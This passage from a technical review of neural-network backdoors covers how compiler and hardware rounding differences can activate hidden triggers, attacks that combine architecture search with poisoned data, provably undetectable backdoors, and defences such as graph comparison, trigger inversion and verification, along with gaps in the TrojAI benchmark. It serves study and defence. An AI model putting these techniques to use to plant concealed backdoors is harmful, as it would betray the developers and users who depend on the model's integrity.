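There also appears to be no published study of how often PAIT-ONNX-200 is wrong. JFrog, which promotes a rival scanner, found that more than 96% of the Hugging Face models marked "unsafe" by pickle scanning were false positives, but that figure concerns code in pickle files, not branches in a graph. *DITTO* (2026) also measures false alarms, but only for pickle scanners. *Beyond F1* (2026) examines the causes of false positives in three open-source tools, ModelScan, ModelAudit and Fickling, but doesn't test Guardian.

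SoccerTwos.onnx would be a good file to analyze first because it is small enough for a person to trace the suspicious branch and work out what it does. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

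## Attacks that need two stages to work

A hybrid attack has parts at two or more stages of a model's production, for example in the trained weights and in the compiler. The parts can depend on each other, so that the backdoor works only when all of them are in place. Alternatively, each part can be a complete backdoor, so that the others remain if someone finds one.

Suppose a defender has one check for each part of an attack, and each check finds its part half the time, independently of the other. If the attack needs both parts, finding either one stops it, so it succeeds a quarter of the time. If the parts are duplicates, the defender has to find both, so the attack succeeds three quarters of the time. An attacker may still prefer parts that depend on each other, because a part that does nothing alone can pass an inspection. One part may be an ordinary tool that the victim chose.

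### A clean model that becomes harmful when compiled

Chen and colleagues built such an attack, DcL-BD (for "deep learning compiler backdoor"). The attacker trains a model and publishes it on a site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads it, measures its accuracy, scans it for backdoors and finds nothing wrong. The developer then compiles it with an official, unmodified compiler, and the compiled version has a backdoor.

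| | Clean image | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Correct class | Correct class |
| Compiled model | Correct class | Attacker's class |

In DcL-BD, the attacker controls only the model's weights, and the attack works with an unmodified compiler. ImpNet requires a malicious compiler but works on any clean model.

Attacks on quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, follow the same plan. Chen and colleagues cite four earlier papers, the first from 2021, in which a harmless-looking model acquires a backdoor when someone quantizes it. Quantization usually changes a model's numbers far more than compilation does, so DcL-BD has much smaller changes to exploit.

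### Why compilation changes the numbers

DcL-BD relies on the rounding differences that appear when a compiler changes the order of additions. A processor with two cores, for instance, can add half of a long list on each core and then combine the two sums. The standard 32-bit format rounds each result to about seven digits. With only three, the effect is easy to see:

| Order of addition | First step | Second step | Result |
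|---|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 | 101 |

Both orders are valid, and the second happens to give a result closer to the true sum of 100.8. In ordinary models, such small differences almost never change an image's predicted class.

### How the attack uses the difference

Suppose a neuron in the first layer adds these three numbers when the trigger is present. The sum is 100 in the original model and 101 in the compiled one. The attacker sets the neuron's bias to -100, so after the ReLU the neuron outputs 0 in the original model and 1 in the compiled one. If a later layer multiplies that output by 50 and adds it to the score for the attacker's class, only the compiled model changes its answer.

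To do this in a real network, Chen and colleagues split the model at its first activation function. $M_1$ is the part before that function, $C_1$ is the compiled version of $M_1$, and $M_2$ is the rest of the network.

The attacker first designs the trigger, a small patch in the top left corner of the image, so that it pushes the outputs of $M_1$ above anything that clean training images produce. The next step is to find a threshold $V$, which the paper calls a guard bias, that separates one of the four cases from the other three:

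$$M_1(x),\; C_1(x),\; M_1(x_t) \;<\; V \;<\; C_1(x_t)$$

$x$ is a clean image and $x_t$ is the same image with the trigger. The attacker searches each channel of the first layer's output for a threshold that puts at least 95% of the values on the correct side. If no threshold qualifies, the attacker lowers the requirement by five percentage points at a time. Finally, the attacker subtracts $V$ by changing the bias, and fine-tunes $M_2$ to give the attacker's class in the fourth case and the correct class in the others. A compiled program normally can't supply the gradients that training needs, so the attacker trains the original $M_2$ and relies on its compiled version behaving almost identically.

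One threshold works for nearly every image, even though rounding could go either way. The paper doesn't explain why, but the reason is probably that the patch is fixed. A first-layer filter covers only a few neighbouring pixels, so where it lies entirely inside the patch, it computes the same sum regardless of the rest of the image. The rounding difference at that position is then the same for every triggered image.

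ReLU can turn two nearly equal values into zero and a tiny positive value, but it can't widen the gap between them, so Chen and colleagues are only partly right that the activation function amplifies the difference. The later layers have to magnify the tiny value enormously, and the paper doesn't report how large their weights become. The trigger may also help by making the first layer's outputs larger, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers. Neighbouring 32-bit values are about 0.0000001 apart near 1 and about 0.00006 apart near 1,000.

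The attack needs all three steps. When the researchers left out either the trigger design or the guard bias, they got an ordinary backdoor, which worked on about 66% of triggered images both before and after compilation. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell to about 38% and the attack didn't work at all.

### No malicious operation in the graph

The attacker changes only learned parameters, and the compiler makes the same rewrites it would make to any model. Neither adds a trigger detector, branch or other malicious node. By the definitions used so far, the backdoor is in the weights, and retraining from scratch would remove it.

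DcL-BD is a boundary case of an architectural backdoor, included here because its weights are harmless until a compiler reorganises the graph. Comparing the graphs before and after compilation would show only the usual merged operators, and a review of the compiler's source code would find nothing malicious.

### Results across 36 combinations

Chen and colleagues prepared six image classifiers for three compilers: PyTorch's own, TVM and ONNX Runtime. They tested each on an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics processor, which makes 36 combinations. For each model, the table shows how often triggered images received the attacker's class, as a range over its six combinations.

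| Model | Images | Chance level | Before compilation | After compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 10.4–10.8% | 100% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 9.7–10.0% | 100% |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% |
| VGG19 | CIFAR-100 | 1% | 1.0–1.1% | 99.94–99.98% |
| ResNet34 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.6–1.9% | 99.88–100% |
| ResNeXt29 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.5% | 0.6–1.1% | 96.64–100% |

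The abstract gives the attack success rate as 100%. The rate is exactly 100% for 20 of the 36 combinations and below 99.8% for only four, all with ResNeXt29. The original and compiled models classified at most nine in 10,000 clean images differently. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points, a drop that a developer without an untampered copy of the model would be unlikely to notice.

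The researchers scanned the models before compilation with Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two newer detectors, SCAn and MM-BD. The scores were close to those of clean models, while those for a conventional backdoor called BELT were noticeably different. This is expected if the trigger has no effect until the model is compiled. The paper reports no scans of the compiled models.

The threshold lies just above the value that the trigger produces in the original model, so a slightly stronger trigger should cross it without compilation. Neural Cleanse, which searches for input changes that force one class, could find that stronger trigger. It apparently didn't, since its scores were normal, but the paper doesn't discuss this. The narrow margin should also make the trigger fragile. Chen and colleagues found that changing the trigger's size or the corner it was placed in had little effect on the results,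 but they report no tests with image noise, JPEG compression or a printed patch.

(The comparison with BELT contains an oddity. With ONNX Runtime on the graphics processor, the two attacks have identical success rates, to two decimal places, for all four models on which DcL-BD fell short of 100%. One column may partly repeat the other by mistake, which would affect the comparison but not the main result.)

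The attacker doesn't always need to know the victim's compiler. The backdoor in a VGG19 model prepared for ONNX Runtime on the Intel processor worked in all six settings, although other models transferred less well. The attacker can also target a single setting. One ConvNet had a 99.8% attack success rate when compiled with PyTorch for the graphics processor, but stayed near chance in the other five.

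In smaller tests, DcL-BD also reached 100% with two other compilers, Nvidia's TensorRT and the MLIR-based IREE. After compilation, the language models BERT and RoBERTa gave the attacker's answer 99% of the time on two text datasets. For restaurant and shop reviews, the trigger was a disclaimer that the comment was personal and might not reflect other people's opinions. The attack is therefore unlikely to depend on one faulty compiler. But compilers change often, and the paper doesn't report whether a backdoor prepared for one version still works with the next.

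### "Natural triggers" in public models

Chen and colleagues then looked for similar failures in models that no attacker had prepared. They took the 100 most downloaded models in their survey of Hugging Face in January 2025, including Microsoft's ResNet-50, and compiled them with PyTorch on a GPU. They found what they call a natural trigger in 31 of them.

The search starts from an ordinary photograph and adjusts it until the model's two highest scores are almost equal, so a rounding difference can change the predicted class. If the original and compiled models disagree about the adjusted image, the search replaces the least important pixels with random values. It continues as long as the two models disagree at least 80% of the time. The pixels it can't replace are the natural trigger.

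This is much weaker than a usual trigger. An attacker can't add it to an arbitrary photograph, because it fills much of the picture. In one published example, the search replaced 25,373 pixels, which is about half the image if the model takes 224×224 inputs, as many ImageNet classifiers do. The attacker also can't freely choose the result, because rounding only decides between two classes that were already tied. The search method resembles how researchers make adversarial examples, and nobody hid anything in these models.

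It is also surprising that the ties remain, because random values in half the picture would normally move the two scores apart by much more than a rounding error. The paper doesn't explain this, and an independent replication would be valuable.

The researchers' tests on 100 ordinary images left open whether a compiled model always predicts the same class as its original. If the finding holds, none of the 31 compiled models always does, because the search produced a disagreement for each one.

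### Fine-tuning and compiler verification

Chen and colleagues tried fine-tuning as a defence on three of the prepared models and measured the attack success rate after compilation.

| Model | Unmodified model | DcL-BD | DcL-BD, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 9.95% | 100% | 24.43% |
| VGG16 | 9.95% | 100% | 18.39% |
| ResNet18 | 1.10% | 99.99% | 4.78% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the attack, which again fits a backdoor stored in the weights. The rates remain above those of an unmodified model, however, so the paper concludes that fine-tuning is insufficient. Fine-tuning also doesn't prevent natural triggers. Depending on the model, between 88 and 126 of 1,000 starting images still led to one afterwards. The paper gives no counts from before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether the number changed. Fine-tuning also requires labelled data and computing time, which someone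 who downloads a finished model may not have.

The other defence Chen and colleagues consider is formal verification of the compiler. An existing method can check rewrites in MLIR, a framework for building compilers, but it supports only a limited set of them and looks for errors of logic, not rounding differences. A verifier that treats numbers as exact would approve every rewrite that DcL-BD relies on. Chen and colleagues propose tools that bound the numerical differences, but leave these tools to future work.

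Because the attack's parts depend on each other, a developer could also disable it by switching to another compiler. This would have stopped the attack in the ConvNet aimed at a single setting, but not in the VGG19 model that worked in all six settings.

### When the graphics processor completes the attack

A newer attack uses the choice of hardware as the second stage. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that two graphics processors can add the same numbers in different orders, which can change the result slightly. In the paper's example, a calculation whose exact answer is 1 gives about 0.99999994 on Nvidia's A100 and 0.99999905 on its H100.

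The attacker picks one image and adjusts the weights until the model's two highest scores for it are almost tied. The attacker then tries many small variations of the model until one classifies the image differently on the two processors. Some variations rearrange the neurons, which changes the order of additions but not the result in exact arithmetic, and others flip five bits in the weights. A developer who tests the image on one processor would see the correct class, while customers served by the other would get a wrong one.

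The researchers tested three ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia setups, with 100 target images for each pair of setups. The attack usually succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. The clear exception was ResNet-18 when the pair was an A100 and a virtualised share of an A100. The attack always failed there because the two setups gave identical results to the last bit. The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

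This attack is narrower than DcL-BD, whose patch works on almost any image, because each backdoor affects only one image chosen in advance. An attacker can put several backdoors in the same model, but success rates fall with each additional image, and the attack was no longer effective with five. The attack is also further from an architectural backdoor, because the attacker adds no operations to the model and no pattern to the input. Without a trigger in the input, it doesn't meet Langford and colleagues' definition of a backdoor. Möller and colleagues treat the hardware as the trigger instead.

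### A searched architecture with poisoned data

The other measured combination begins with EVAS, which searches for architectures that are easy to attack. Pang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could also tamper with the user's fine-tuning data. They altered some images with their trigger generator and mixed them with clean ones. When the altered images made up as little as 0.01% of the data, the attack success rate rose to as much as 100%, and clean accuracy didn't suffer. If the user fine-tuned on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 0.01% would be five images.

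The architecture and the poisoned data can each create a backdoor without the other, but they don't simply duplicate each other. On CIFAR-10, the EVAS network had an attack success rate of 74.4% after fine-tuning on clean data, so the architecture didn't need the poisoned images. BadNets showed that poisoned data can also put a backdoor in an ordinary network. Pang and colleagues conclude that data poisoning can greatly strengthen a backdoor in the architecture. The combined attack is more than ordinary data poisoning only if the architecture contributes to its success.

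An ordinary architecture might well have done the same. The generator follows an earlier attack that trained ordinary networks to respond to a different trigger in each image, and ResNet18 already gave the attacker's class for 53.9% of altered images after clean fine-tuning. Pang and colleagues' preprint compares EVAS with ResNet18 and two random architectures on clean data, but reports results with poisoned data only for EVAS. Testing ResNet18 with poisoned data would show whether the searched architecture helps. The architecture would add nothing if ResNet18 also reached 100% with 0.01% of poisoned data, but it would be making the poisoning much more efficient if ResNet18 needed ten times as much.

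*On the Security Risks of AutoML* (Pang et al.) reported that networks found by architecture search are more vulnerable to poisoning than manually designed ones. This is indirect evidence that an EVAS architecture might make it easier to implant a backdoor by poisoning, since a network that learns quickly could pick up a trigger from fewer examples. But the study didn't test EVAS, and its poisoned data contained no trigger.

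### The survey's three hybrid categories

Childress and colleagues divide hybrid attacks into three categories and cite one work for each.

| Category | What the attacker does | Work cited | Stages attacked in that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture with compiler | Builds in a backdoor, then uses a malicious compiler to hide or reinforce it | *ImpNet* | Compiler |
| Architecture with data poisoning | Supports an altered structure with a little poisoned data | The published version of the EVAS paper | Architecture search and fine-tuning data |
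| Multi-stage concealment | Combines an altered design, poisoned data and changes during compilation | Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Model definition |

Only the second attack has been tested, and the experiment lacks the comparison needed to show what the architecture adds. The other two are extrapolated from attacks that work at a single stage.

The first category mostly covers duplicate parts. According to the survey, removing one part of the backdoor might leave another intact. Elsewhere, Childress and colleagues describe a malicious compiler that restores a branch after the user has removed it from the graph. This would probably work, since ImpNet can add its branch to a clean model. But the attacker must control both the model's design and the compiler, and an attacker who controls the compiler can already insert a backdoor that no check of the model definition will find. Adding one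 to the definition as well gives reviewers something to find and may lead them to look further.

The third category describes parts that depend on each other and are harmless alone. But the checkerboard detector cited for it is a complete backdoor that needs neither poisoned data nor a malicious compiler. No work cited in the survey demonstrates an attack with interdependent parts across all three stages. Each extra stage would also add a way for the attack to fail, for example if the user trained on different data or chose a different compiler.

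DcL-BD fits none of the three categories, because neither its compiler nor the structure of its graph is malicious. The survey describes the first category as one where the attacker controls the whole pipeline, whereas a DcL-BD attacker needs to control one stage and make a good guess about another.

Childress and colleagues also write that "recent forensic scans confirm this hybrid route", referring to Protect AI's unconfirmed findings in public model files. Even if tampered export tools had added the flagged branches to harmless architectures, as the survey claims, the attack would have taken place at only one stage.

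## Which checks can find a backdoor at each stage

A check can find a backdoor only in the artefact it reads. Human and language-model code reviewers read the model definition, repository scanners read the exported file, and the Batch Isolation Checker checks an ONNX graph for leaks between users. The table lists the other main checks.

| Check | What it reads | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
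| Graph comparison | Exported or compiled graph | A trusted copy of the intended graph |
| Trigger inversion | The model's outputs, and sometimes its gradients | A few clean inputs |
| Weight analysis | Learned weights | Usually examples of clean and backdoored models |
| Activation analysis | Values inside the model while it runs | Inputs that contain the trigger |
| Fine-pruning | Activations on clean data | Clean data for further training |
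| Formal verification | Graph and weights | A small model and a limit on how far inputs may differ |
| Signatures and build records | Files and logs | Trust in the people and tools behind them |

### Comparing a graph with a trusted copy

Graph comparison doesn't run the model, so it needs no test data and works however rare the trigger is. A program starts at the inputs of both graphs and pairs operations that have the same type, settings and sources of data. It ignores operation names, which tools often change. Any operation without a match counts as a difference.

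The table compares the six-node classifier from the start with a copy that contains the trigger detector and the bonus for class 2.

| Operation | Data source in the trusted copy | Data source in the delivered file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear layer | Input | Input | Same |
| ReLU | First linear layer | First linear layer | Same |
| Second linear layer | ReLU | ReLU | Same |
| Trigger detector | None | Input | Added |
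| Bonus for class 2 | None | Second linear layer and trigger detector | Added |
| Softmax | Second linear layer | Bonus for class 2 | Changed |
| Argmax | Softmax | Softmax | Same |

Tracing the added operations backwards from the softmax leads to the raw input along a path that the trusted copy doesn't have. A reviewer then has to explain two operations instead of reading the whole network. The comparison must also cover constants, because an attacker could change a threshold in an existing operation without adding a node.

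Childress and colleagues recommend that developers save a specification of the architecture while building the model, to serve as the trusted copy later. For a well-known architecture, the published design might be used instead. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) argue that any departure from a standard design would need a justification, and that a buyer can check the network definition fairly easily on receipt.

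Comparing a model with its published design is a less reliable check for models from public repositories. PyTorch's own ResNet18 differs from the published one, so a comparison would show differences unrelated to an attack. A network from architecture search may have no published design.

### Compromised references and harmless differences

Comparing a model's graph with a trusted copy finds only changes made after that copy. If the attacker wrote the model definition, a faithful export also contains the backdoor, and the two graphs match. In HiddenLayer's person detector, for example, the planted code was already in the PyTorch source before conversion to ONNX. Comparison also finds nothing in an EVAS network or a DcL-BD model, since neither attack alters the advertised graph.

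Compilers can make a graph comparison report harmless differences. If a compiler merges the first linear layer and the ReLU into one operation, the comparison reports two missing operations and one new one, although the classifier computes the same function. A network with 50 such pairs would produce 150 differences, and a malicious branch would add only a few more. The compiler may also merge parts of the branch with legitimate operations, which makes the branch harder to recognise.

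One way around this is to compile the trusted copy separately, with the same compiler and settings, and compare the two results. Harmless rewrites then appear in both, so they don't show up as differences. This exposes edits to the delivered file, but an infected compiler such as ImpNet's would add its branch to both versions, so the comparison would miss it. An equivalence checker such as Scalify can tolerate the rewrites without a second compilation, but it also needs a graph from after the malicious step.

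Childress and colleagues propose comparing the graph after every compilation step, with each step supplying a proof that a program can check. They present the Batch Isolation Checker as an existing example, but it analyses a single ONNX graph before deployment and proves only that users' data stays separate.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger inversion works only if a nearly correct trigger has a partial effect. A backdoor learned from poisoned data usually behaves this way, but one that checks for an exact match, such as ImpNet, does not.

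*DeBackdoor*, a recent method for developers who can run a model but can't look inside it, shows the difference clearly. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, score each candidate trigger on a small set of $b$ clean images:

$$\mathrm{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $\delta(x)$ is the probability of the attacker's class on the altered image minus the highest probability of any other class, and $\lambda$ is a constant. The score is a smoothed version of the attack success rate. Unlike the ordinary rate, it can rise before any image changes class.

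The table gives made-up values for one image and a trigger of nine pixels, with $\lambda = 5$.

| Correct pixels | Learned backdoor: δ | Score | Exact-match branch: δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.9 | 0.01 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.73 | −0.9 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

The search can improve the trigger one pixel at a time for the learned backdoor, but for the exact-match branch the score stays flat until all nine pixels are right. Popovic and colleagues use simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end, and they cite proofs that it finds the best trigger given enough steps. When the score is flat, though, the method is no better than guessing. Guessing can find nine black or white pixels in a known place, because they have just 512 combinations, but it is infeasible for ImpNet's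 300-bit image trigger.

The backdoor that multiplies the output by zero causes another difficulty because all classes tie even with the correct trigger. $\delta$ is then 0 and every class scores 0.5, below the 0.95 threshold that Popovic and colleagues call standard.

Some architectural detectors are easier to find. The checkerboard formula's score doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged, so almost any mix of pure black and pure white pixels scores high. There are 512 ways to fill a 3×3 window with these two colors, and the 510 that contain both score about 5,000 or more, far above ordinary image content. A search that tries such patches would probably trigger the backdoor at once.

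Popovic and colleagues tested their method on eight attacks, including patches, faint overlays and image warping. On models from a public competition, it separated clean from backdoored models perfectly in every setting but one. None of the eight attacks adds operations to the graph. The paper's threat model includes attackers who control the architecture, and Childress and colleagues suggest that the method could uncover some architectural backdoors, but both are extrapolations from backdoors in the weights.

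Existing tests don't settle whether defences such as Neural Cleanse can find backdoors in altered architectures. Neural Cleanse failed on EVAS models mainly because their triggers are input-specific, and Clifford and colleagues reported no measurements for ImpNet. Childress and colleagues cite an architectural backdoor for language models that Miah and Bi (2024) designed with such defences in mind.

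Finding a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model. DeBackdoor did worse in only one setting, where the competition allowed patches of 10×10 pixels on handwritten digits only 28 pixels wide. A patch that large can turn most digits into an 8, so the method found working triggers in clean models. Reese and colleagues call weaknesses that arise without an attacker natural trojans, and warn that they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a malicious one.

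### Weights and activations

Weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the learned weights. Reese and colleagues describe methods that calculate averages, norms and other summaries for each layer, then train a classifier on models known to be clean or backdoored. These methods are fast because they don't need to run the model, but they work much worse on large networks.

An architectural backdoor may leave no trace in the weights, as Langford and colleagues showed with their identical sets. A trigger detector that sometimes fires on clean images would leave some trace, but a defender would have to distinguish it from the normal variation between training runs.

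Activation analysis examines the values computed inside the network. Childress and colleagues discuss two such methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, which look for a group of training images that the network processes unusually. Both assume that the training data includes poisoned images. An attacker who changes only the graph adds no poisoned images, and a dormant trigger detector leaves the activations on clean images unchanged.

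A defender who records every intermediate value while the model is in use can locate the backdoor's branch when a triggered input arrives, because the output of the backdoor's trigger detector changes from 0 to 1. STRIP also needs a triggered input.

Before deployment, a defender could list the operations whose outputs never vary on clean data. The list would include a dormant trigger detector, but also harmless operations that only handle array sizes and neurons that happen never to activate. It would therefore help the defender decide where to look, as would the interval bounds that Bober-Irizar and colleagues proposed.

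### Pruning neurons and removing branches

Fine-pruning ranks the neurons or filters in a learned layer by their average activation on clean data and deletes the least active ones. A backdoor branch made of fixed operations isn't included in that ranking, so after pruning it still reads the input and overrides the output.

The further training that follows doesn't help either if the branch multiplies the output by zero, because multiplying by zero has the same effect whatever the weights are. Fine-pruning might still weaken the checkerboard design, because its signal has to pass through learned layers to reach the output.

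Of the attacks in this reference that alter an architecture, only EVAS has published fine-pruning results, and its network has no dormant branch. The argument that fine-pruning fails against a dormant branch therefore rests mainly on the branch's structure and on the retraining experiments. Those experiments are strong evidence because retraining from scratch replaces every weight, while fine-pruning changes only some.

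Once someone has found the branch, deleting it is a better remedy. Childress and colleagues advise defenders to remove the suspect operations, check the model's accuracy, and export the model again with a trusted compiler. They add that if the attack still succeeds in around 40% of cases, other branches remain. But defenders need to know the trigger to measure the attack's success rate, and comparing graphs doesn't reveal the trigger.

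They also credit Bober-Irizar and colleagues with cutting attack success from 100% to 2% by removing the checkerboard branch. The source of the remaining 2% is unclear, but removing the whole branch should stop the attack.

### Proving that nearby inputs are safe

Formal verification can prove a statement about more inputs than anyone could test. For a classifier $f$ and an example $x$, the usual statement is:

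$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$$

Some verification tools try to prove that changing every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ never changes the predicted class. Childress and colleagues describe two, Reluplex and its successor Marabou. Such a tool either proves the statement, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time or memory.

Whether such a proof rules out a trigger depends on how much the trigger changes the pixel values. In the table, the image area is mid-grey and $\varepsilon$ is 8 brightness levels out of 255.

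| Trigger | Largest change to a pixel value | Covered by the proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white checkerboard | About 128 levels | No |
| Pure red square | About 128 levels | No |
| ImpNet's image trigger | 1 level | Yes, if the tool reads the infected graph |
| Ma and colleagues' invisible trigger | 1 level | Yes, if the tool can handle the detector's operations |

A model with the checkerboard backdoor could pass the check on every test image, because the triggered versions lie far outside the range the tool examined. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 128 wouldn't help, since changes of that size can turn one object into another, so even a perfect classifier would fail the check. The defender could instead let the pixels in one 3×3 patch take any value and keep the rest fixed. A 32×32 image has 900 positions for such a patch. Each position would need its own proof, and the 900 proofs would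 cover only that image.

An image with ImpNet's trigger is close enough to the original for a verification tool to cover it, but the tool normally reads the graph from before compilation, which does not contain the backdoor. The proof would be correct for that graph but would not apply to the compiled program that runs.

An input that makes the statement false isn't necessarily a trigger, because ordinary networks often change their answer after small, carefully chosen changes to the input. A failed proof therefore isn't enough to tell a backdoored model from a normal, fragile one.

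Model size is the other obstacle. According to Childress and colleagues, current tools time out or give bounds too loose to be useful on models with more than roughly ten million parameters. Gemma-2B, the small language model in Küchler and colleagues' attack, has about 200 times that many.

### Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds

A digital signature uses a hash, a short string calculated from all the bytes in a file. Changing even one byte gives a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. If someone adds a branch to a signed ONNX file and reposts it as the original, checking the signature reveals the change. The check doesn't examine what the model does, so it can't detect a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it.

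Other records cover more of the process.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The file hasn't changed since someone signed it | Whether it contained a backdoor by then |
| Provenance record | Which source, data and tools went into the file | Whether each of them was harmless |
| Reproducible build | Anyone with the same source and tools gets the same file | Whether the shared tools add a backdoor |
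| Attestation | A machine is running the approved file | Whether the approval was justified |

A reproducible build exposes tampering on one company's build server, because an independent party who repeats the build gets a different file. It doesn't expose ImpNet if both parties use the same infected compiler, because they would produce the same backdoored binary. The files can also differ without any tampering if the compiler times several versions of the code and keeps the fastest.

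Childress and colleagues suggest diverse double-compiling to detect Thompson's self-copying attack. The defender compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the final binary matches the suspect one, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, provided that the second compiler doesn't contain the same attack. Somebody still has to read the source code, because ImpNet's malicious function could be plainly visible there, and both binaries would then contain it.

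The survey proposes a similar record for architecture search. The search would log every candidate with its score and random seed, and each entry would include a hash of the previous one, so nobody could change earlier entries unnoticed. Such a log would show that an architecture won the search. However, an attacker running EVAS could publish an accurate log, because the search itself favours architectures that are easy to attack.

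In July 2025, Childress and colleagues found that tools for signing, reproducible builds and audit logs existed, but no cross-industry standard required them for neural networks. They also wrote that the EU's AI Act requires risk documentation but doesn't specify any attestation of a model's architecture. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues recommended combining provenance checks with careful data sourcing, input filtering and continuous monitoring, because no single safeguard is enough. They consider it impractical for one organisation to vet every outside dataset and model it uses.

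### Backdoors that no test of the weights can find

Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain conditions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) started this line of work. Its most general result applies to users who can run a model but can't look inside it, and assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as nearly all of cryptography does. For users who can read the weights, the paper gives two constructions, both for networks with a single hidden layer.

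*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result for readable weights to deep networks that meet three conditions. The first layer must multiply the input by a random matrix $A$ that compresses it, and training must not change $A$. The remaining layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

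The attacker generates $A$ together with a secret vector $z$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to any input then hardly changes what the later layers receive:

$$A(x + z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

Suppose $A$ has the single row (1, −0.99) and $z$ is (1, 1), so $Az$ is 0.01. Adding $z$ to the input (3, 5) gives (4, 6), which changes the output only from −1.95 to −1.94. It is easy to find $z$ in an example this small, but for a large matrix, finding any comparable pair of inputs would require breaking the learning-with-errors assumption, which underlies some encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

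The backdoor makes two different inputs look nearly the same to the network. In a preliminary experiment with pictures of clothes, researchers altered an ankle boot so that the network placed it closer to the original picture than to another ankle boot. In most attacks described so far, a small trigger instead produces a very different answer.

For a matrix with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, the distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 100 inputs for every output, this is 0.1, so even a test with unlimited computing power would flag backdoored models at most about ten percentage points more often than honest ones. The attacker's advantage in finding such pairs grows roughly as $2^{n/m}$. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions for readable weights, someone without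 the backdoor can find stronger adversarial examples than its owner can.

The honest and backdoored training procedures produce the same graph and differ only in how they generate the random numbers in the first layer. This does not hide an added branch, because a graph with two extra operations always differs from a trusted copy. Comparing the two can reveal the difference without a statistical test.

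Finding a backdoor doesn't always make it possible to find its trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues' construction for users who can't look inside the model adds a check for a valid digital signature hidden in the input. Someone who could read the graph would see the check but couldn't produce an input that passes it. Graph comparison would therefore find this backdoor, even though trigger inversion never would.

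A model can have a backdoor even when its computational graph has none. BadNets had already put one in an ordinary architecture, and the same theorem shows that for some networks a defender can't find the backdoor even by reading every weight. The theorem's conditions are restrictive, however, and the proof, which Bogdanov and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, doesn't cover standard image classifiers as people normally build them, because those networks train their first layer.

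The paper also suggests using the backdoor as proof of ownership. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can then confirm that the model gives nearly the same output for $z$ as for an input of zeros.

### Did TrojAI test structural backdoors?

Researchers could measure how often each check works with a public benchmark that includes structural backdoors. TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, is an obvious candidate. In each detection round, the US standards institute NIST scored competing teams on how well they separated clean models from backdoored ones.

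Childress and colleagues contradict themselves about TrojAI. In two passages, they say that Round 15, which they date to 2024, introduced hidden branches in the graph, and they call the round the first public benchmark of this kind. In their tables, however, they describe TrojAI's coverage of structural attacks as minimal and say that the programme focused on data and weights.

The programme's records support the tables. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds from 2020 to December 2024, and none of their names refer to architecture. The fifteenth round after "round0" is a question-answering round from August 2023. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) describes its training set as language models, some poisoned with a known trigger, and doesn't mention altered graphs. For a round in April 2024, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* places the triggers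 in the model weights.

In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues write that the programme's backdoors are in the values of the weights, and they mention architectural backdoors only to exclude them as easier to discover. TrojAI therefore did not test architectural backdoors, and even calling its coverage of them "minimal" overstates it. Its results, such as the relative success of trigger inversion, are weak evidence about whether the same methods would detect a fixed branch.

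The reason for leaving out architectural backdoors is only partly convincing. The same report elsewhere calls them "highly insidious". A buyer can easily find them by comparing the model with a trusted definition, but the programme also considered attackers who repost altered models on Hugging Face under similar names, and a buyer may have no trusted definition for those models.

According to Childress and colleagues, BackdoorBench includes only a few simple structural triggers, and the NeurIPS Trojan Detection Challenge and BackdoorLLM include none. The researchers propose new test sets that label the malicious operations, include branches added during compilation, and test whether a backdoor remains after fine-tuning. To measure false alarms, the sets would also need harmless variation, such as two clean versions of ResNet18 or the same clean model before and after compilation.
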